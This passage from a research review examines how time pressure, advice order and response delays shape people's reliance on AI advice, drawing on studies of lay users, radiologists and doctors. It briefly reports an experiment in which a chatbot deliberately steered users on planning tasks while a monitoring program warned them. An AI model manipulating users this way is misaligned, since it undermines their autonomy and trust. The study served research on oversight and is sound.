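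Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, interpret the earlier research in much the same way. They also cite a 2022 experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people moved further from wrong AI predictions when they had more time. The studies also measured different things, since Cao and colleagues looked at how often people followed suggestions in general, while the overreliance figures from the alien task cover only poor advice.

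Overreliance in the judgment-first alien group rose slightly under time pressure, from 36% to 44%, although anchoring on one's own answer should have reduced it. This is probably because the timer also rushed the first answer, and people have less reason to defend an answer they rushed. If a designer has to save ten seconds in a judgment-first tool, taking them from the revision will probably make people more likely to stick to their first answer, while taking them from the first answer may make people more willing to abandon it.

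Time pressure can also make people worse at telling good advice from bad. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, always before seeing an AI's verdict. The AI was a simple text classifier, and the researchers chose the reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. Some people saw only the verdict, some also saw highlighted words, and some got an explanation that ChatGPT had written to fit the verdict, whether or not the verdict was right.

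All participants could earn 50 cents for each correct answer, but in one set of reviews they had to answer within 30 seconds to earn it. They took about 20 seconds on average in that set, compared with 30 in the untimed sets, so they hurried more than the limit required. Accuracy fell slightly.

On the stricter measure of reliance from Schemmer and colleagues, people who saw the ChatGPT explanations switched to correct advice significantly less often under the time limit and gave in to wrong advice significantly more often. Haduong and Smith attribute this to heavier reliance on the AI, and one participant admitted going with its decision when timed. But heavier reliance alone would have produced more switches to correct advice, not fewer. It seems more likely that hurried people read the explanations less carefully. Among people who saw no explanations, the time limit made little difference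 to how often they accepted correct advice.

### When mistakes cost money

Financial penalties are another kind of performance pressure. In another set of reviews, Haduong and Smith took away 80 cents for every wrong answer, expecting that people with something to lose would use the advice better. The penalty made people spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer on the AI's advice, but their accuracy hardly changed.

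The task may explain this result. People working alone spot fake reviews only about 55% of the time, slightly better than guessing, and in the drift-diffusion model extra time barely improves accuracy when the evidence is that weak. The penalty might help more on a task where careful people can find the right answer. On this evidence, though, a designer should not assume that raising the stakes will have the same effect as a better procedure, or that longer reading times mean better decisions.

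The penalty's effect also depended on the type of explanation. People who saw highlighted words accepted correct advice more often under the penalty than without it, while those who saw the ChatGPT explanations accepted it about 5% less often. Haduong and Smith suspect that the threat of losing money made people suspicious of explanations that sounded generic.

### Experts against the clock

The studies using aliens and hotel reviews show how lay people behave on unfamiliar tasks. Experts might have more confidence in their own answers, or enough practice to work quickly without relying on the AI. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) tested 28 pathology staff, most of them pathologists and more than half with over 15 years' experience. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each image, first alone and then, at least two weeks later,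 with a real image-recognition model's estimate on screen. The model was very accurate on about half the images and made large errors on some of the others.

For half of the images, a bar counted down 10 seconds, and the image blurred when three-quarters of the time had gone. As with the aliens, people could still answer late. Reliance was

|final − alone| / (|final − AI| + |final − alone|)

where the vertical bars mean the size of the difference, ignoring its sign. A score of 0 means the expert ended where she had been when working alone, and 1 means she ended on the AI's estimate. The mean was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it (p = 0.005, one-tailed).

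The difference is statistically clear but small. An expert who said 40% alone and then saw an AI estimate of 60% would end at about 50% without the countdown and 51% with it. The measure also counts movement away from the AI as reliance, so an expert who went from 40% to 30% after seeing the AI's 60% would score 0.25. Hurried estimates may vary more from one occasion to the next, which could account for some of the increase.

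Time pressure can increase experts' reliance on AI advice without making them abandon correct judgments more often. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a reanalysis of the same experiment, found that experts gave up a correct earlier estimate for a wrong AI one at a rate of about 7%. The countdown did not make this more frequent, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth. Having the AI still improved the experts' overall performance and reduced the harm that the countdown had done when they worked alone. More experienced experts relied on it less. The paper notes that earlier research on automation had found both more and less reliance under time pressure, so a small increase in one pathology task doesn't establish how experts in general behave.

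The experts saw the AI's estimate along with the image, so this was an advice-first test, even though they had done a solo reading weeks earlier. The increase in reliance is therefore consistent with the advice-first result with the aliens, though much smaller.

In an emergency, experts may decide before the advice is ready. Mastrianni and colleagues asked 35 surgeons, emergency doctors and other trauma clinicians to judge 12 simulated cases based on real injured children. As a voice reported each patient's condition, the clinicians decided whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether they needed brain surgery. The reports lasted about 90 seconds on average, and clinicians had until 30 seconds after the report ended to decide. In some cases they had no AI, in some a display summarised the findings as they came in, and in the rest the display also gave recommendations when the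 report ended. The AI was simulated, and 75% of its recommendations were correct.

Across 816 decisions, the odds of a correct decision were 80% higher when clinicians saw both the summary and recommendations than when they had no AI (odds ratio 1.80, p = 0.01). The summary alone made no significant difference compared with no AI (1.26, p = 0.33). The two displays also did not differ significantly from each other (1.44, p = 0.15), so the results do not show that the summary was useless or that the benefit came entirely from the recommendations. Neither display changed how long clinicians took to reach a first or final decision.

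Clinicians gave most of their final answers while the voice was still reporting. In 134 of the 408 decisions for which the AI had a recommendation, the clinician had answered and moved on before it appeared. When the recommendation arrived in time, the clinician had usually already decided. The display was meant to support clinicians while they were deciding, but for many of them the recommendations served as a check on a judgment they had already made, as in a judgment-first design. One emergency doctor found the recommendations useful even when they were wrong, because "it forces me to stop and think." Twelve other participants said they had ignored them.

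Clinicians changed a wrong answer to a right one after seeing a recommendation in only 16 of the 408 decisions, or about 4%, so the recommendations may not explain the whole improvement. Wrong recommendations did little visible harm. Clinicians submitted 34 wrong answers after seeing a wrong recommendation, but they had already chosen 26 of those answers before seeing it. Accuracy did not differ significantly whether the recommendation was right or wrong.

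This result is encouraging for hurried experts, but it doesn't show the effect of time pressure. Every case had a time limit, so there were no untimed cases for comparison, and clinicians ran out of time on only 8 of the 816 decisions. With such a tool, the timing of the advice may matter more than the length of the time limit. An early recommendation could reach the clinician before she commits to a decision, but it would be based on less information about the patient, and she would be more likely to anchor on it.

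### A one-hour limit with current AI tools

Most of these experiments used simulated AI or simple models that gave one recommendation at a time. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, studied 40 experienced freelance programmers who built small web applications with whatever current AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Instead of counting accepted recommendations, the researchers recorded the steps each person took and used a language model to estimate how many steps the same work would have needed without AI. If that number is m and the person actually took n steps, the offloading score is

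(m − n) / m

Programmers with one hour saved an average of 45.1% of the steps their task would otherwise have taken, compared with 30.8% for those with four hours (p = 0.018). The one-hour group handed more parts of the task to the AI, reused more of its output directly and went back and forth with it less.

Simpler measures did not detect this. The share of AI-written code that people kept was 15% when they had one hour and 5% when they had four, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.072), and their ratings of mental workload were almost identical. A team that tracks only accepted suggestions or self-reported workload could therefore miss a change in how people use the AI. The evidence is a little circular, though, because Padmakumar and colleagues expected time pressure to increase reliance and used the result to argue that their score works.

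Programmers who offloaded more to the AI generally did worse on ten questions about how their own program worked, but a few scored high on both offloading and the questions. These few had used the AI to learn about parts of the task that were new to them, so a high offloading score does not necessarily mean that a programmer relied on the AI too much.

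## Whether the person should judge before seeing the advice

People in a hurry seem to stay with whichever answer they had first, their own or the software's, so the order matters even before anyone sets a deadline. A designer can have the software show its advice first, ask for the person's judgment first, or hold the advice back until the person requests it or a set number of seconds has passed.

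### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Before the advice appears | Hoped-for effect on anchoring | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice-first | Nothing, as case and advice arrive together | None, and she may anchor on the AI | Little, unless she chooses to check |
| Judgment-first | The person records an answer | Her own answer competes with the AI's, but may become the anchor | A full decision, then a comparison |
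| On request | She works alone until she clicks for advice | Some protection, if she thinks before clicking | As much as she likes |
| Fixed wait | The case stays on screen without advice | Some protection, if she forms a view while waiting | Time for certain, thought perhaps |

The last three arrangements are forms of cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue that people rarely weigh each recommendation and its explanation on the merits, because that takes effort. Instead, people form a general impression of how good the AI is and use it to decide whether to follow the advice. If so, a better explanation won't help much, since few people will read it closely. The argument for cognitive forcing is that something else has to make them think about the case at hand.

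Each forcing step relies on a different motive. Someone who records an answer and then sees that the AI's answer differs may wonder why. Someone who has to wait may form a guess and then use the explanation to test it. Giving advice only on request is based on the idea that people take more interest in advice they asked for. It also avoids the resistance that unsolicited advice can provoke when it contradicts what they already think.

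Of the four, only judgment-first records what the person thought before seeing the advice, so a team can use the stricter measure of reliance in ordinary work as well as in experiments. The person may enter that judgment carelessly, but the log of a 30-second wait records only the time that passed.

### Meals and a 30-second wait

Buçinca and colleagues tested all four arrangements on 199 online workers. Each person looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. Both choices came from lists of about ten, so someone guessing would pick the right ingredient about 10% of the time and get both choices right about 1% of the time.

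The AI was simulated and correct on 75% of meals. Whenever it was wrong, it had overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and recommended replacing a different one. Two designs showed the advice and an explanation at once, and one of these added a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Three used a forcing step (a first answer, a button to request the advice, or a wait), and one had no AI. In the fixed-wait design, the screen showed "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds, although the researchers had prepared the advice beforehand. Each person completed two blocks of 12 scored meals, with a different design in each.

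| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Whole answer right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Followed the AI's whole wrong answer | – | 30% | 26% |

With forcing, overreliance fell from 64% to 48% on the choice of ingredient (p = 0.003) and from 30% to 26% on the whole answer, though the second drop was not significant. Forcing also recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost to wrong advice. On the meals that the AI got wrong, people found the right ingredient 49% of the time without AI and 27% of the time with AI advice and a forcing step.

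Overall accuracy did not change. People with a forcing step did much better on the quarter of the meals where the AI was wrong, so they must have done somewhat worse on the rest. Working back from the averages, the share who found the right ingredient when the AI was right fell from an estimated 72% to about 67%. This suggests that forcing made people more sceptical of good advice as well as bad.

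The experiment can't show whether the 30-second wait worked. Buçinca and colleagues pooled the three forcing steps for their main results and found no significant differences among them, but a study of this size could easily miss one. A wait might do as much as a required first answer, or nothing at all. (A slow response can also change how good people think the answer is, which is a separate matter from whether they use the time to think.)

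Users rated the forcing designs as more complex than designs that gave advice immediately, at 2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale. They also trusted and liked the forcing designs slightly less, but neither difference was significant, and they found the task no harder. Buçinca and colleagues nevertheless describe a trade-off between what works and what people like, because people who gave lower ratings for trust and preference did better on the meals that the AI got wrong. Some of that link may not come from the design, since people who distrust the AI will reject more of its bad advice under any design.

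To see who benefited, Buçinca and colleagues split people by "need for cognition", a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys hard thinking. In the half that enjoyed it more, forcing steps reduced overreliance in the ingredient choice from 77% to 57% (p = 0.004). In the other half, overreliance fell from 50% to 37%, which was not significant. The researchers warn that forcing steps could widen the gap between people who like to think and people who don't.

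The evidence for that warning is weak. Falls of 20 and 13 points are not very different, and the paper reports no test of whether one is larger than the other. When the AI was wrong, both halves got much better at finding the right ingredient, from 8% to 29% in one and from 9% to 26% in the other. The half who enjoyed thinking trusted and liked the forcing designs less, while the other half rated both kinds of design about the same.

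### Where forcing steps have failed

Later experiments have given less support to cognitive forcing. Vejandla and colleagues (2026) tested three forcing steps with 373 people making decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study as finding that none of the steps reduced the bias introduced by the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. The earlier warning about who benefits from cognitive forcing fits this result better than it fit the earlier data.

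Another remedy for the same kind of decision is to change the form of the advice. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), people read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers randomly assigned the man's race and religion. When a biased AI flagged features of a case instead of recommending an action, people's decisions stayed unbiased. So if a system's main risk is a biased recommendation, removing the recommendation may help more than delaying it.

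Poonsiriwong and colleagues ran a test in which 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them. A second program watched the conversation and warned some of them. Without any warnings, people went along with the steering 71.7% of the time, and simple warnings at the moment of steering cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to each warning, the figure was 63.0%, which was not significantly different from the result with no warnings or with simple ones. Writing a response did not show the extra benefit one might expect from making people think harder, but with only 30 people in each group, it may have helped a little or done some harm.

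Forcing steps may also work differently when the advice is text that people can edit. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, had 34 people write customer-support answers from a reference document, with help from a language model that sometimes made things up. Forcing steps improved the answers overall but did not significantly reduce the damage from invented text. People who already had a correct answer often added the AI's text to the end of it, even when the two conflicted. They could not have kept both in a yes-or-no decision, where a person must either keep her answer or give it up.

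Recording an answer first may make people worse at judging the advice in another way. *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) found that psychologists trusted and accepted an AI's recommendations more when these matched their own expert judgment. This is partly sensible, since agreement between two independent opinions is evidence that both are right. But if a psychologist and the AI make the same mistake, she will feel surer of the wrong answer than if she had worked alone.

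*Who Does What?*, a 2026 review of the roles people give language models in decisions, concludes that whether to make thinking easier or force it depends on context, and cites work in which forcing it made automation bias worse. In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, published in Communications of the ACM, a researcher named Riva suggests that professionals in medicine or law may tolerate the extra effort, but that consumers usually abandon systems that demand it, even when it improves their decisions.

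### Radiologists who kept their first answers

In the *Who Goes First?* experiment (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), professionals did not much like friction either. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at a pet healthcare company each read 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's output with the image. The other eight recorded their findings first and could revise them after seeing the output. The AI was a set of neural networks that the company was considering using. It gave a confidence level for every finding and put a red flag on those at 60% or above.

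Judgment-first made the radiologists agree with the AI less. Their final answers matched its output on 89% of findings under judgment-first and 91% under advice-first (p = 0.04). The gap looks small because most findings were absent from most dogs, and nearly all the radiologists marked them absent. Of the findings that the AI flagged, radiologists reported 65% under judgment-first and 71% under advice-first.

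The 60% threshold allows a test of anchoring because a finding with 59% confidence is almost as likely to be real as one with 60%, but only the second gets a flag. Radiologists reported 20% of findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it under advice-first, compared with 25% and 40% under judgment-first. The jump at the threshold, estimated across all confidence levels, was more than twice as large under advice-first (p < 0.01). Most of the difference came from findings that did not threaten the animal's life. For critical findings, the order made almost no difference to how often radiologists reported what the AI had flagged.

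Agreeing less with the AI helped when the AI was wrong and hurt when it was right. Fogliato and colleagues analyzed these two cases separately for the findings on which they expected experts to disagree least, where the correct answer was most certain.

| Accuracy on the least disputed findings | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advice-first | 96% | 62% |
| Judgment-first | 94% | 66% |

Across all findings, the AI alone was 94% accurate, the advice-first group 91% and the judgment-first group 90%. The two groups did not differ significantly. Neither group's accuracy improved much with the advice, although an AI that is more accurate than the people it advises should help them.

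The judgment-first group hardly used the advice. They changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, and revised only 5% of those on which they and the AI disagreed. They often spent little time on the AI's output, and their final answers were in effect those of radiologists working without AI. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished case feels like an interruption, and that it might help to bring back only the disputed findings. The software instead returned the radiologists to a list of 33 items, most of which needed no second look.

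Recording a first answer did not measurably lengthen the task, which surprised the researchers. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But individual radiologists averaged anywhere from about one minute to more than six, and the groups had 8 and 11 people, with standard errors of 22 and 36 seconds. The experiment could therefore have missed a slowdown of a full minute per image. Judgment-first did feel slower to the people who used it. They rated the AI's contribution to their speed at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.2 in the advice-first group (p = 0.05), and found the advice useful on 17% of images, compared with 36%.

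When radiologists reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, those who had seen its advice first wanted a colleague's opinion in 22% of cases, compared with 9% for those who had judged first. Someone who has already committed to an answer may feel less need to ask. A team that relies on second opinions to catch mistakes should check whether requiring people to judge first leads them to ask for fewer.

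These results are a useful check on the studies of lay people, whose findings conflict. Fogliato and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which people made slightly better predictions when they answered first, and a similar 2021 experiment that found no anchoring and no difference in performance. In the alien-treatment experiment, the order affected overreliance only when a timer was running.

### Doctors and a GPT-4 colleague

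The judgment-first radiologists might have revised more if the AI had discussed their answers with them. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested this kind of exchange in a randomised trial between December 2024 and January 2025. Seventy US doctors worked through written cases based on real patients. For each case, they had to list possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against, choose a final diagnosis and propose next steps. The researchers instructed a version of GPT-4 to form its own view, compare it with the doctor's, and comment on where the two agreed and differed.

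The 27 doctors in the advice-first group could use the AI from the start. The 43 doctors in the judgment-first group answered using ordinary resources such as medical databases and web searches, then pasted their answers into the AI and either revised or kept them.

| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment-first doctors, before AI | 75% | – |
| Judgment-first doctors, after AI | 82% | 688 seconds |
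| Advice-first doctors | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | – |

Doctors scored clearly higher with AI than without it, whether they saw its advice before or after making their own judgment. Those who saw the advice first scored 3 points higher than those who judged first, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.22), and the plausible range runs from about 2 points in favour of judging first to about 8 in favour of seeing the advice first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient, the advice-first doctors scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026).

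The trial had no separate control group. The 75% is the score of the judgment-first doctors' own first answers, so some of their improvement to 82% could come from reconsidering the case. They might also have tried less hard the first time because they knew AI help was coming. This second effect is probably small, because doctors without AI had a median score of 74% on the same cases in an earlier trial.

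The difference in time was not significant either (p = 0.11). But six judgment-first doctors sometimes departed from the procedure, for example by pasting in the case without their own answers. When Everett and colleagues excluded those six, the judgment-first average rose to 723 seconds and the difference became significant (p = 0.016). Excluding people afterwards makes the comparison less fair, but here it probably gives a better idea of how long the full procedure takes.

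Even the smaller gap could matter on a busy team. An extra 57 seconds is 9% more work per case, which would raise the three reviewers' utilisation in the earlier queueing example from 0.83 to 0.90 and roughly double the wait.

The doctors were far more willing to revise than the radiologists. Fourteen of them sent the AI nothing beyond the required case and answers, and all fourteen still changed something afterwards. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of judgment-first cases and fell in 8%. Unlike in the X-ray study, the AI was much better than the doctors at the task, it usually set the two opinions side by side, and the doctors had to either revise or keep each answer. Any of these differences could explain why the doctors revised more. They did not seem to mind the extra step. In the judgment-first group, 95% said they would use the tool in their daily work, almost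 the same share as in the other group, though all the doctors had volunteered for a study of AI.

Judgment-first also created a problem that older systems did not have, because a language model can anchor on the person's answers. The researchers had told their model to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but it received both in the same message. In a sample of cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI had seen only the case, its list included all three of a judgment-first doctor's diagnoses for that case 3% of the time. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

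An AI that copies the doctor's answer removes much of the point of a second opinion. A doctor who has missed the right diagnosis needs an AI that has not seen her answer, and a copied answer is weak evidence that she is right. Instructions did not prevent the copying. The reliable fix is to run the model on the case alone and store its answer before it sees the doctor's. The model can run while she works, so this need not add any waiting time.

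### First, second and concurrent readers

Radiologists have compared these orders for longer than anyone else. They call them second reading (judging before seeing the software's output) and concurrent reading (seeing the output from the start). The main tradeoff is between time and missed findings. A 2023 review of software that looks for lung nodules on CT scans, *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists’ Assessment*, found that concurrent reading shortened reporting times and second reading lengthened them. In two studies in the review that compared the orders directly, sensitivity was about 2 percentage points higher with second reading, so radiologists would miss about two fewer nodules in every 100. The review still describes concurrent reading as much more practical, because radiologists' schedules are full.

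*Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a 2023 guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, takes a similar view. It describes concurrent reading as faster with slightly worse performance, but calls the comparative data limited and the results varied.

Those two points of sensitivity may not come from the order, because second reading also gives the radiologist more time with the scan. A fair test would give concurrent readers the same total time. If they found as many nodules as second readers, the benefit would come from the extra time, and a designer could get it without asking for a first answer.

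Concurrent reading can also reduce missed findings compared with having no AI. In *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time*, van Winkel, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues (2021) asked 18 radiologists to read 240 three-dimensional breast scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial neural-network system and once without. With the AI on screen, the average reading time fell from 41 seconds to 36 and the share of cancers missed fell from 25.4% to 20.8%, with no increase in false alarms. The study didn't test second reading, so it shows only that seeing the AI's marks from the start can be better than never seeing them.

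In that study, twelve radiologists got faster and six got slower. Readers who could click on a mark and jump straight to the right layer of the scan saved 19% of their time, while those without this feature saved only 4%. Readers with the feature saved the most time, about 30%, on the scans that the AI had scored as least likely to show cancer. Radiologists should spend less time on those scans if the score is right. But if the AI gives its lowest score to a scan with a cancer on it, they will look least carefully at that scan, and nothing else will catch the mistake.

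In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists checked mammograms from 220 women. Either an AI or another radiologist had already drawn boxes around suspicious areas, so the checkers saw the advice before forming a view. Across both kinds of first reader, they dismissed only 13 of 316 correct detections and 193 of 394 false alarms, and they found 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed.

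The checkers were therefore better at removing wrong boxes than at noticing where a box was missing. The same four people did not read the scans without the AI, so it isn't clear how many of the remaining 32 cancers they would have found on their own. Still, the result points to a weakness of showing the advice first, because a radiologist can examine and reject a false alarm, but no box draws her attention to a cancer the AI missed. Measuring only how often radiologists agree with the AI would hide this weakness.

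The radiologists' final decisions were less accurate when the AI had read first (80.8%) than when a human had (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms than the human first readers. When Sossavi and colleagues compared first readings that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after the AI, so the radiologists were not simply deferring to it. Telling them who or what had made the first reading also increased their corrections (p = 0.029). Adding this label takes much less effort than a forcing step, although the benefit may depend on radiologists continuing to expect mistakes from AI.

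### What patients think of the order

Patients may care whether a doctor makes her own judgment before seeing an AI's advice, even if the order makes no difference to her accuracy. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) ran two online experiments in which members of the German public imagined four visits to an eye doctor. Some read about a doctor who used no AI, others about one whose AI highlighted features of the retinal images, and others about one whose AI also suggested a diagnosis.

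In the first experiment, with 489 people, trust in the medical decision averaged 5.37 out of 7 when the AI only highlighted features and 5.00 when it suggested a diagnosis (p = 0.002). The second experiment, with 570 people, also varied whether the doctor examined the images independently before seeing the AI's output or looked at both together. People rated the diagnosing AI less favourably than the highlighting one when the doctor looked at both together, but not when the doctor examined the images first. In their written comments, people worried that an AI mistake would bias the doctor.

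The order did not clearly affect whether people would follow the doctor's advice (p = 0.07), and the loss of trust was modest, at a third of a point on a seven-point scale. The participants were imagining the visits, and nobody told them whether the AI had been right. The order could reassure real patients only if they knew about it, but a clinic that uses judgment-first could tell them in a sentence.

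### Choosing an arrangement

The choice between advice-first and judgment-first depends heavily on how good the AI is. Suppose that judgment-first raises accuracy by g points on cases where the AI is wrong and lowers it by l points where the AI is right. If the AI is right with probability p, judgment-first gives the higher overall accuracy when

(1 − p) × g > p × l, or equivalently p < g / (g + l)

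In the meal experiment, g was 19 points for the choice of ingredient and l was about 5, if results for forcing steps in general also apply to judgment-first. That puts the break-even point at an AI accuracy of 79%. The simulated AI was right 75% of the time, so the two arrangements should have come out almost level, as they did. For the veterinary radiologists' least disputed findings, g was 4 and l was 2, so the break-even point was 67%. Their AI was right far more often than that, so advice-first should have had a slight advantage. The inputs are rough, especially in the X-ray study, where the standard errors were as large as the differences. But the direction is clear enough. Requiring a first answer helps less as an AI improves, because the AI makes fewer errors for it to prevent and it interferes with good advice more often.

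Accuracy treats all mistakes as equal. If following wrong advice does k times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the condition becomes

(1 − p) × g × k > p × l

With the X-ray figures and an AI that is right 94% of the time, having the person judge first is worthwhile only if k is at least about 8. A wrong recommendation to operate might well reach that value, but a wrong note about a harmless finding would not.

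Showing the advice first therefore suits work in which the AI is clearly more accurate than its users, time is short, and someone can undo mistakes later. It needs another safeguard against what the AI misses, because people rarely look for findings it hasn't marked.

Asking for the person's judgment first makes sense when following bad advice would do serious harm and the person can do the task well alone. Someone who could only guess gains little from recording the guess. This order also suits organisations that need a record of an independent opinion, or whose patients or customers expect one. The second step needs as much design work as the first. The software should keep the AI's answer separate from the person's, return only to the points where they differ, and ask for a decision on each. Otherwise, people may leave nearly everything unchanged, as the radiologists did.

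There is little evidence on how well advice on request works by itself, because the meal experiment pooled it with the other forcing steps. It probably works best for experienced people who know which cases are hard for them, and when failing to ask would do little harm. It is a poor way to catch oversights, because a radiologist who has not noticed a nodule has no reason to ask for advice about it.

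A fixed wait is the hardest option to justify. Nobody has shown that waiting 30 seconds reduces overreliance by itself, and adding that wait to every case in the queueing example would raise utilisation from 0.83 to 1.17, so the backlog would keep growing. A short wait may be reasonable if the person has plenty to examine in the meantime and requiring an answer would be impractical, for instance when their hands are busy. But the screen should not display a false message that the AI is still working, because users who found out would have good reason to trust the rest of the screen less.

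## How quickly to show the answer and its explanation

Unlike a fixed wait, most delays come from the software itself. For decades, designers' advice was to make these delays as short as possible.

### A tenth of a second, one second, ten seconds

The advice rests on three thresholds. A response within about 0.1 seconds feels instantaneous, one within about 1 second preserves the user's train of thought, and after about 10 seconds the user's attention drifts. The thresholds go back to Robert Miller's 1968 analysis of how people converse with computers, and later usability guidance adopted these round numbers. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) treats them as approximate ranges, not exact limits, and adds that, on Miller's analysis, a pause of about 4 seconds can already disrupt a conversation.

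How much delay people tolerate depends on what they are doing. Dragging and scrolling need a response within about 0.2 seconds, while someone who has asked a question will accept a short pause. Tan and colleagues cite an experiment in which an extra half-second on each action led people to explore less of a data set and learn less from it. Similarly, a radiologist scrolling through the layers of a scan needs the images to move as she scrolls, even if the AI's marks take several seconds to appear.

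Waiting for older software had no benefit, because the result was the same however long it took. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, often give better answers when they take longer, and chatbot companies now offer both "fast" and "thinking" modes. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) timed 324,029 first exchanges on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare chatbots. Between February 2025 and May 2026, the median answer took 20 seconds to finish, twice the longest threshold, although the first words usually appeared sooner.

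Suppose a slower mode takes 30 seconds longer per case and is right on 90 cases in 100 instead of 80. Over 100 cases, a reviewer who waits for each answer loses 50 minutes and gets 10 more correct recommendations, which is 5 minutes of waiting for each. If the software can start before she opens the case, she can get them without waiting.

### Two, nine and twenty seconds

Tan and colleagues tested the effect of latency when answer quality stays the same. They had 240 American adults, all regular users of AI assistants, do three tasks with GPT-4o. Half had writing tasks, such as inventing a slogan, and half had advice tasks, such as helping someone weigh a promotion against a new job. The researchers delayed the first word of every reply by 2, 9 or 20 seconds, then released the text at a fixed speed. Each person had the same delay throughout and saw only a pulsing cursor while waiting.

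People sent about as many prompts and copied about as much text whether they waited 2 seconds or 20. But the 2-second group rated the answers as less thoughtful (5.76 on a seven-point scale) than the 9-second group (6.09) and the 20-second group (6.11) did. It also rated them as less useful than the 9-second group did (6.19 against 6.44), while the 20-second group's usefulness ratings did not differ significantly from those of either group. Ratings of trust, clarity and workload did not depend on the delay.

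These differences between high scores are small, and they don't show that anyone did better work after a longer wait, because Tan and colleagues did not score the finished slogans and advice. People's comments suggest that few used the time to think. Of the 140 who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Only 5, all in the 9-second group, described doing something useful themselves, such as rereading the instructions. Some people with the longest delay wondered whether their internet connection had failed.

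### When slowness looks like a fault

Earlier experiments had found that people trusted slow algorithms less. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 people. In most of them, participants read about the response time instead of experiencing it. They read that a colleague or a statistical program called StatCast had made a prediction "immediately" or "after a long pause", and rated how accurate they thought it was.

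In a study about forecasting sales, people rated slow predictions from an algorithm called StatCast slightly lower than fast ones (4.69 versus 4.91 out of 7). They rated a human colleague's slow predictions much higher than fast ones (4.85 versus 3.34). Efendić and colleagues attribute this difference to how hard people think the task is. About four in five thought that forecasting sales was difficult for a person, and about as many thought that it was easy for an algorithm. A slow colleague seems to be doing the job properly, while a program that is slow at an easy task may seem faulty.

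The effect also held for choices with money at stake. In the last study, 200 people saw an algorithm's predictions for 12 football matches, each with a stated response time of either 1 to 3 seconds or 11 to 13 seconds. They chose three predictions and earned a small bonus for each one that came true. Fast predictions made up 63.5% of their choices, although the researchers had assigned the times at random. In another study, one group saw only fast predictions and the other only slow ones. The gap between their ratings grew from 0.44 points on the first match to 0.78 on the twelfth. Staff who use a slow tool every day might therefore come to trust it less over time.

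These results conflict with Tan's less than they seem to. When Efendić and colleagues described a prediction as very difficult because little information was available, people rated slow predictions as more accurate than fast ones. Tan's participants may have thought that career advice was hard for an AI, and by 2026 many of them had probably learned from chatbots' "thinking" modes that a slow answer could be a careful one. If people compare the time taken with the time they think the task should take, no single delay will always seem right. For example, software that usually marks a scan in 2 seconds will probably seem broken when it takes 15.

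### A wait that people used

In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) found that slow responses helped people tell good advice from bad in simple visual recognition tasks. Park (2020) reports in *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* that people followed good algorithms more when the response was slow, and bad ones somewhat less. In interviews, participants said they used the wait to think about the task and to compare their own way of estimating the answer with the algorithm's.

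Those people had a picture to judge while they waited. Someone who asks a chatbot for a slogan has handed the task over and has little to do until the reply comes, which may be why so few of Tan's participants used the time. Most of Efendić's participants only read about a delay, so it could change their impression of the prediction but not give them time to think.

The two effects lead to different decisions. Suppose that a delay only makes the advice look better, so that people follow it d percentage points more often whether it is right or wrong. If the AI is right with probability p and the decisions are yes-or-no, accuracy changes by

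(2p − 1) × d

If the delay instead gives people time to think, so that they follow right advice d points more often and wrong advice e points less often, accuracy changes by

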